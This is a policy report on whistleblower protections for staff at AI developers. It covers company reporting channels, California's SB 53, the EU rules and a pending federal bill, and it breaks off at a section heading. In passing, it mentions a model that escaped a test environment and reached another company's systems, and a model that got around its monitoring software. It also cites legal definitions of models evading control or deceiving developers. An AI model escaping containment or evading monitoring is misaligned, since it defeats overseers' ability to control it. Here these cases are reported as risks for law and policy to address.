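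A company could therefore protect itself from immediate disclosure by building the process the letter asked for. Managers would then have a reason to take internal reports seriously, because an employee they ignored could publish. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit strengthened voice in much the same way.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law usually protects people who report that their employer has broken a rule. A bank employee who reveals that her manager is hiding losses can point to the law against it. But suppose an AI developer cuts its tests of a new model from six weeks to one, and no law requires any tests. A researcher who thinks the model could help someone build a weapon has no violation to report, and if she goes to a newspaper, she may be the only one who has broken an obligation.

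The signatories' central argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The difficulty is partly circular, since legislators cannot ban a dangerous practice they don't know about, and the people who could tell them have little protection until the practice is illegal.

Later statutes narrowed this gap but did not close it. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

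Existing law may cover more than employees assume. Legal experts told the news site Transformer that protections for people who report financial irregularities could help AI workers who can frame their concerns that way. For example, a company may have misled investors if it told them it tests every model thoroughly but doesn't. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also quotes Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who doubted that even a law about public health would clearly cover dangers such as AI persuasion.

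One argument for keeping illegality as the test is that a broken rule is easier to establish than a dangerous plan. Another is that a right to warn about any risk would also protect employees who are mistaken or merely resentful. The usual answer is to protect only people with reasonable grounds for their belief. Developers already claim to do this internally. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that their policies protect good-faith reports and do not require certainty.

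### Objections to the letter

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then admitted after publication that it had tried an early version in Bing before a joint safety board reviewed the test. Platformer also complained that such letters contain surprisingly little about what safe development would look like.

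Confidentiality may explain some of the signatories' vagueness, since former staff still had to keep OpenAI's secrets, and Platformer accepted this as a possible explanation. But they could have described a good testing process without revealing any secrets. Still, the letter's demands don't depend on any particular scandal. Someone who thinks the signatories' fears are exaggerated can still want employees to be free to report what they see.

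A more serious worry is that publication itself could do harm. A document showing how a model's safeguards fail would help attackers as well as regulators, and nobody can take it back once it is public. OpenAI (2026) cites the national security implications of its technology as a reason to keep forbidding staff to reveal trade secrets.

The letter's conditions address only part of this. A test result that shows a model to be dangerous can be both a trade secret and the kind of information the signatories wanted employees to be free to disclose. The signatories also did not say who decides whether an internal process is adequate or has failed. An employee who makes that decision may leak in good faith and be wrong, but the protection is worth very little if the company decides. An independent organization could make the decision instead, so the demand for one matters more than its place at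 the end of a list suggests.

OpenAI could also reply that in April 2024, two months before the letter, it had opened an Integrity Line that takes anonymous reports around the clock. But the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

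Evidence from outside AI gives some support to that advice. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for more openness about whistleblowing, notes that three-quarters of people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower program had first tried to solve the problem internally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024, reports in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. The two figures describe different groups, but if they described the same one, people who began internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight outside. The true ratio could be quite different, but some difference is almost inevitable because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

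### The channels inside the companies

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. The three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told employees to approach their manager, human resources, the legal department or the Integrity Line. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a 13-page version that treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Staff can now report missing precautions, gaps in testing or risks from a model's new abilities, even if nobody has broken a law or company rule. As written, the new policy answers the letter's complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

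The new policy still treats the two kinds of report differently. If an employee reports misconduct, which includes deliberate violations of OpenAI's safety policies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigate it, and update her within 30 days (OpenAI, 2026). A safety concern gets a review with no deadline, which OpenAI expressly says is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

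Suppose an employee reports that the tests before a launch were too short. The compliance team consults experts and learns that senior managers knew how long the tests had lasted and approved the launch anyway. It can then close the matter without deciding whether the tests were too short. If the managers had not known, the employee's complaint could change the outcome. So the channel is useful for telling leaders about a risk they have missed, but much less useful for objecting that leaders have knowingly accepted too much risk. Most of the objections in this report are of the second kind.

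AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any leading developer and judges that it wholly or partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI also found no right of appeal in the policy and no way for a dissatisfied employee to go directly to the board's safety committee. It warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, because most American technology workers have contracts that let either side end the job at any time.

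Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three internal routes for raising concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the rules for the anonymous channel in December 2025. Employees use an outside company's software to report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if the complaint is about the officer.

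This channel covers breaches of the safety policy, so it has the same weakness that the signatories saw in whistleblower law. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. In early 2026 the company weakened its commitment to pause development, and an employee who thought the change reckless had no breach to report. She could object in the general forum, but not anonymously.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is the fullest comparison of the companies' policies, though it relies on what the companies reported about themselves in November 2025.

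| Company | Concerns the policy covers | Anonymous reports | Protection for going outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breaches of law or of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress concerns | Technical safeguards, plus confidentiality for people who give their names | In all the situations listed |
| Anthropic | The same, plus misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | The same as OpenAI | In all the situations listed |
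| Google DeepMind | The same as Anthropic | Technical safeguards | In all the situations listed |
| xAI | Breaches of law only | Allowed, with no technical safeguards specified | Only for reports to a competent regulator |

OpenAI's answer in the last column appears to overstate its protections. The question gave regulators, journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders, but OpenAI noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. xAI's policy doesn't cover anything that is dangerous but legal, which is the limitation the letter criticized.

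Meta did not take part, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) links to the company's online reporting line and code of conduct. The Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

### The campaign for publication, and help for insiders

An employee who cannot show a lawyer her company's whistleblowing policy will find it hard to judge whether to trust it. In July 2025, AIWI (2025) started the Publish Your Policies campaign with more than 35 signatories. It asked developers to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and later figures on how well they work. Only OpenAI had published its policy when the campaign began. Anthropic published its partial policy in December, and AIWI noted that no scandal had forced it to. In January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published theirs. Google has made its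 code of conduct public but not its more detailed internal policies.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish. One developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, declined to name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

AIWI also helps insiders directly through its Contact Hub, which connects them with nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and it offers grants towards legal defense. Another nonprofit, Psst.org, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. These services reduce *c*, the cost of speaking up, for people who could not otherwise afford advice. They are most useful before an employee reports anything, because a lawyer can tell her which laws apply and which documents she may safely keep.

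AIWI's Third Opinion service is for employees who are unsure whether what they have seen is dangerous and can't ask colleagues without revealing their doubts. An employee can put questions anonymously to an independent expert whom she and AIWI choose together. The service is the closest equivalent to the independent organization mentioned in the letter. Because the employee must not reveal confidential information, the expert can say whether a kind of test is adequate in general but not whether the company ran it properly.

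### How the demands have fared in practice

Developers have moved furthest on non-disparagement. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2025 matched its promise of May 2024, and Anthropic has made a similar promise. Meta is the main exception. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organize, ruled some of Meta's clauses illegal. Meta also used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book criticizing the company. At a public event in London in 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Her dispute was not about AI, but AI staff at Meta could reasonably draw conclusions from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026)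 judged that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

Several developers now have anonymous channels, but these only partly match what the signatories described. OpenAI says it cannot access data that could identify an anonymous reporter, and employees have to take its word for this. Employees can go to regulators without telling the company. But a safety concern raised through OpenAI's Integrity Line reaches the board only if the compliance team forwards it, and the company's policy names no independent technical organization to receive concerns.

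Hardly anything is known about how much employees use these channels. No leading developer had published figures on reports and outcomes by the end of 2025, and none appears to have done so since. Anthropic committed to monitoring its system and, according to AIWI, informally gave some information on the system's use to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIWI says many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy, which would keep use low.

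Even if a company published the number of reports it received, the total would not show how many concerns went unreported. Two companies could each receive two reports in a year, though staff at one had 4 serious concerns and staff at the other had 40. AIWI therefore wants companies to publish other measures too, including the share of reporters who stay anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process.

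Progress towards a culture of open criticism is harder to judge. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI says it values and protects robust internal disagreement. It also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether others made it with good intent and after meaningful debate, and says that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is sensible advice for most workplace disputes, but it could also be a polite way of telling a safety researcher to drop the matter. The policy lists media leaks as misconduct, so it offers much less to people who want to speak outside the company.

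None of these companies has publicly promised to protect staff who publish confidential information about risks as a last resort. OpenAI's closest provision is in the appendix on the European Union, where the law requires it. Under that provision, going to the media may be protected if an employee has already reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably sees an imminent danger to the public, or if she fears that the authorities would expose her to retaliation. An OpenAI employee in Dublin whose concern falls under those rules may therefore have something close to what the signatories asked for, while a colleague in San Francisco who gave the same document to a newspaper would be breaking company policy.

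## Whistleblower laws for AI developers' staff

The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for protections that the law did not provide. Since then, California has passed a law that protects some AI developers' staff, and the European Union has applied its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. Members of the US Congress have proposed a broader law, which has not passed. All of these measures lower *c*, what staff stand to lose by speaking up.

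Much of that cost is the risk of punishment. Let *r* be the chance that an employer retaliates, *D* what the employee would lose, *w* the chance that a court or agency then takes her side, and *R* what she would recover. The expected cost is

*c* = *r*(*D* − *wR*).

Suppose dismissal would cost an employee a year's salary of $300,000 and $1.25 million in unvested equity, so *D* is $1.55 million. If *r* is 0.3 and no law protects her, speaking up costs her $465,000 on average. A law that gave her an even chance of recovering everything would halve that to $232,500. If fear of a lawsuit also made her employer less likely to retaliate, so that *r* fell to 0.1, the average cost would be $77,500. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows how a law can help employees who never go to court, by deterring retaliation.

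No court can make a whistleblower's colleagues trust her again or make another company hire her. A law also does little to raise *p*, the chance that speaking up works, unless the person who receives her report can act on it.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, and it took effect the following January. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

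The law protects an employee who reports that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but the activities do not have to be illegal. This partly addresses the signatories' complaint about ordinary whistleblower protections.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, however. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

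- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

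The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up gradually. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of chatbots that contribute to mental health crises by encouraging users' delusions. Even if a company knew that its chatbot was doing this to thousands of people, its staff might have no catastrophic risk to report. An employee who fears losing control of a model is in a better position, because she has to show only that the risk is foreseeable and material, not that a disaster is likely. The law does not specify how small a risk can be and still count as material.

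Staff can also report violations of the transparency rules in the same bill. Those rules require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking a published safety promise, which used to be at most a breach of company policy, can now be a breach of state law. But the developer can still lawfully weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a truthful justification within 30 days.

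### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53's own protections apply only to "covered employees," who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The final text supports the complaint about eligibility, since it omits the contractors and unpaid advisers covered by an earlier version and does not mention former employees. The law should protect AGI safety researchers, who by Kokotajlo's estimate were only about 1 percent of OpenAI's staff in late 2024, and many security staff and product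 testers. Most engineers probably fall outside it, including most of those who build the models.

One argument for the narrow definition is that risk staff are most likely to recognize a catastrophic risk, and that a company can more easily train and notify a small group. Other employees also keep their rights under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53's transparency rules, but does not generally protect a warning about something dangerous and legal.

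Under SB 53, covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent researchers. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. It therefore could not use a non-disparagement agreement to stop a safety tester from writing to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not prevent it from enforcing the agreement over a newspaper interview.

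Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, who need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. OpenAI's compliance team can therefore no longer decide whether a concern reaches the board if SB 53 covers the report.

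If a developer retaliates, a covered employee can sue. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. These burdens of proof matter because employers seldom admit to retaliation, and the two sides can give incompatible accounts, as in the disputed firing of an OpenAI executive in January 2026. A judge can issue an order protecting the employee before the case is over and can award her legal fees if she wins. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten her colleagues into silence.

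SB 53 does less to make a report effective. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The act gives no official the power to stop a dangerous training run. The attorney general can pass a report to the governor, legislators or the federal government. From January 2027, the attorney general must also produce an annual summary of the staff reports the office has reviewed, which may give outsiders their first figures on how often AI staff report concerns to a regulator.

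### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier developers from January 1, 2027, appears to have no staff protections comparable to SB 53's. But section 740 of the state's Labor Law already covers every industry. It protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception, because most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

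Under Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, including legislators. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to notify their employer, unless an exception applies, such as imminent danger. If the employer retaliates, a court can order reinstatement, back pay and, if the retaliation was deliberate, punitive damages. The section does not expressly void contract terms that forbid such reports.

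Illinois also has a frontier-AI law. Separately, the state's general Whistleblower Act has since 2025 protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to a supervisor or a government agency. Its remedies include reinstatement and back pay. The act also forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent staff from reporting suspected violations to the government.

Under either general law, an employee can qualify for protection without working on safety or foreseeing 50 casualties. An engineer in a developer's New York office may be better protected when warning about a danger that breaks no law than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

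### The European Union

The EU whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, sets minimum standards for national laws. It protects employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants who learn of a breach of certain EU rules through their work. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, under Article 87 of that act.

The directive covers breaches of law, which can include failures to guard against the dangers that worried the Right to Warn signatories. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control over a model, so an employee who reasonably believes that her company has barely tested for such a risk may have a breach to report. As the law requires more precautions, employees have less need for a separate right to warn about dangers that involve no breach.

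A worker covered by the directive can report internally or go straight to an authority. The directive also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, which OpenAI's European policy lists. If her employer punishes her, it has to prove that it had properly justified grounds other than her report. No contract, including an arbitration agreement, can waive her rights under the directive.

Staff can approach authorities such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted reporting tool that lets people send information anonymously, answer follow-up questions and learn what happened to their report. For the first eight months, the office could promise to keep a name confidential, but the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

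A report to the AI Office may also be more likely to change something. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the European market. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. An engineer in California can use the reporting tool, but she would struggle to hold an American employer to the European protection against dismissal.

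### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored it, and members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's center for technology policy (CITP), places the Senate bill in a series of American laws that each protect whistleblowers in one sector, including a 1978 law on nuclear energy.

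The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security failure that might let someone steal an advanced system, or an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and it would protect a person who turns out to be wrong if her belief was reasonable. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law has protected disclosures under this standard for decades, though the general statute that uses it applies only to government employees.

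Staff may report to federal regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to deal with the problem. As in California, the permitted recipients do not include journalists or the general public.

A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof follows an airline whistleblower law and closely resembles California's standard. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. For someone on $300,000 a year who spent a year out of work, double pay would be $600,000, and the extra $300,000 might compensate for some harm that is hard to prove, such as a damaged reputation.

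The bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment," which could matter to former staff who still own shares. If a company excluded a former researcher from a share sale because she had briefed a senator, she would have a good argument that it had broken the law. The bill would not help her if the company excluded her for giving an interview. No contract could waive these rights, and the company could not force her into arbitration first.

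The bill's protection is weaker for employees who disclose confidential documents, because it covers a "lawful act" of providing information. A separate federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only when they do so to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law. A company might therefore argue that an employee acted unlawfully by sending the company's training plans to an agency to show a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

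### An engineer who objects to a legal training run

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Her company, a large frontier developer, is about to start a training run with ten times the computing power of its last one. A smaller model found ways around its monitoring software in tests designed to provoke that behavior. Her managers know this and have decided to go ahead. The company's published framework requires safety tests only after training, so the plan complies with it. She thinks the run is reckless, but no law forbids it.

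| What she does | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Federal bill, if it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager that the run is dangerous | Not protected | Protected if she reasonably believes that the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Sends the same warning to a federal agency or a member of Congress | Not protected | Protected on the same condition |
| Discovers that the company skipped a test its framework requires, and reports it to the attorney general | Protected under section 1102.5 | Protected only if she also reasonably believes that the omission left such a danger unaddressed |
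| Gives the test results to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |
| Refuses to work on the run | Not protected | Not protected |

A staff member whose job is to keep training stable and fast is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. Section 1102.5 does not help her either as long as the company follows its framework. If the company skips a required test, she can report that violation, but it may worry her much less than the decision to start the run.

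A colleague who tests models for dangerous abilities would have more protection in California. He could warn the attorney general about the run or use the anonymous channel. He would have to explain how the model might evade control and cause harm on the scale that SB 53 describes, because calling the run "reckless" would be too vague. If the engineer gave him her evidence and asked him to report it, SB 53 would protect his report but not her conversation with him.

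The federal bill would treat both of them the same way. She would have difficulty showing that the company had failed to respond "appropriately." Its lawyers would say that experienced people had considered the test results and judged the risk acceptable. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a judge or jury might have to decide whether her disagreement was reasonable. This is still considerably better than OpenAI's internal review of safety concerns.

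Protecting the engineer would not necessarily stop the training run. A member of Congress could question the company or hold a hearing, but no American regulator has clear power to halt a run simply because it is reckless. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk." Such a law would raise *p*, because the engineer's report could reach someone able to suspend training before it finished.

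### Grassley's attempt at unanimous consent, and the end of the session

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Senator Rand Paul had done so earlier that month to block a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, and his bill was still pending on November 5.

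Congress does not appear to have passed the bill since. If it has not become law when the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In June 2026, Grassley and his Democratic cosponsor Chris Coons also filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. At the start of December, members were still negotiating what else to attach to the defense bill, and the amendment was not guaranteed a place in the final text.

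Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House in January with whistleblower protections on his agenda. President Trump may be an obstacle, since Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that he considers existing powers adequate to regulate technology companies. He might object less to a bill that protects employees without setting technical rules than to most others, and such a bill has Republican sponsors.

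### What a federal override would do to state protections

Congress or the president could also weaken the protections staff already have. Congress can override a state law. The president cannot repeal one by executive order, but in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

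A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would for three years block state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." The draft would leave some general laws in place, such as those on privacy and civil rights, so general whistleblower statutes like California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive too.

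The effect on SB 53 is harder to predict. Its whistleblower chapter is in California's Labor Code, and the state could argue that it regulates employment rather than AI development. The companies could reply that it applies only to AI developers and exists to manage the risks of their models. Even if the chapter survived, overriding the transparency rules would weaken it, because staff could no longer report violations of those rules. The chapter would then protect only warnings about catastrophic risks, and only when they come from covered employees.

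Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so new federal safety rules could restore some of the protection the engineer had lost. The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. How much protection staff lose therefore depends on which federal rules and protections accompany the override of state law. Grassley's bill would not override any state law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would replace only state AI laws less strict than the federal one.

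### What thirty earlier cases suggest about retaliation and rewards

Nobody yet has good data on how often AI developers punish staff who report them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) provides the nearest evidence. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about it.

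Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker give a range because some cases were unclear. Harassment was the most common form, and employers unjustly dismissed at least six of the whistleblowers. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent. At least 43 percent had feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report. These worries correspond to *c* and *p* respectively, and laws against retaliation address only *c*.

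These figures do not measure an AI researcher's own chance of being punished. Famous cases may involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, because retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. All 30 people also made their information known, so the sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent or was ignored. Retaliation could therefore deter more people than the cases suggest. Even as an estimate for the published lists, a sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and both kinds of selection.

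They recommend protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, and an office with enough staff to handle the reports. They also propose an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. An engineer would need to know this before relying on SB 53 or the federal bill, since protection under both depends on what she could reasonably believe.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive, and money seems to have influenced only 27 percent. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards, because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them. They also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

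The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. If California paid the same percentages, an AI researcher who reported one violation of SB 53 would receive at most $300,000, which is 30 percent of the maximum penalty and far less than the $1.55 million that the employee in the first example stood to lose.

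Larger penalties would make rewards more useful. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day. A reward of 30 percent of the penalty would match her loss after a little over five days at the maximum. The pretraining engineer would still receive nothing for warning about a legal training run, because the company would have no penalty to pay.

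## Three departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026

In one week of February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, news outlets reported three departures from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who opposed one of its planned products. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a letter about the state of the world, and Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and published a newspaper essay opposing its advertising.

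Tech Brew's *One exit after another* covered all three alongside two xAI founders who had left with friendly farewells. It concluded that people responsible for AI safety were leaving "over ethical concerns." But Beiermeister had not chosen to leave, and Sharma and Hitzig differed greatly in how much they told outsiders about why they left.

### Ryan Beiermeister and the planned adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults have erotic conversations. Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, objected inside the company, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. She reportedly argued that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material were too weak and that it could not reliably keep minors away from adult content.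 Other employees and the council that advises OpenAI on users' well-being also had doubts.

OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence, and said that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. Frank Landymore of the news site Futurism reports that she called the allegation "absolutely false" and that the company said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised." She had made no public protest, and her objections became known only through the Journal's sources.

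No court has ruled on the case, and nobody outside the company can say which account is right. The order of events looks suspicious, but objecting to products is part of a product policy executive's job, so she would have been dismissed soon after an objection on almost any date. The colleague who, according to TechSpot, accused her was also using voice, and anyone who assumes that OpenAI retaliated is dismissing his complaint without hearing it. But a company that wanted to punish a critic would be unlikely to admit it.

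For her former colleagues, this uncertainty is a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company dismisses 3 percent of its executives for misconduct each year, and that a company that retaliates dismisses another 10 percent of those who object to its plans. An employee thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her employer retaliates. Then an executive who had objected is dismissed. The chance of this was 13 percent if the company retaliates and 3 percent if it doesn't, so the employee should raise her estimate that it retaliates from 20 to 52 percent.

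The chance that this dismissal was retaliation is only 40 percent, so the employee can think OpenAI probably had a good reason and still become much more afraid to speak. Her chance of losing her job for objecting has risen from 2 percent to 5.2 percent. If dismissal would cost her $1.55 million, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of an objection has risen from $31,000 to about $81,000.

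A company that dismisses someone for genuine misconduct frightens its staff as much as one that uses misconduct as a pretext, and it can't easily reassure them, because publishing the evidence would expose the person who complained. Open retaliation might frighten people more, but it would also give them a shared cause, as the exit agreements did when they leaked in 2024 and employees could read them and be angry together. Employees who signed a petition for Beiermeister would have been vouching for someone who might have mistreated a co-worker.

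In another ambiguous case, reported by Tech Brew that week, OpenAI dissolved the seven-person team led by Joshua Achiam and made him "chief futurist." Achiam had publicly criticized the company four months earlier. He said the team's research was wrapping up, which may fully explain the change, but a nervous colleague could see it as punishment for his criticism.

OpenAI delayed adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors resisted it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics worried mainly about unhealthy attachment to chatbots and sexual content reaching minors, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Beiermeister shared the concern about minors. The company said it wanted to study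 the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported. In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

So the policy changed in the direction she had wanted, less than three months after she lost her job. It is unclear how much she contributed to the change. Investors had joined the opposition by then, and OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week, which suggests that it was cutting side projects anyway. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material that the company released in November, but nothing public connects the tool with her complaint.

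Beiermeister lost her job, and the national press reported the accusation against her. But she later found prominent work as a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm whose website describes her OpenAI job as "leading AI safety work." Her reported objections concerned children and sexual content, and had little to do with the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

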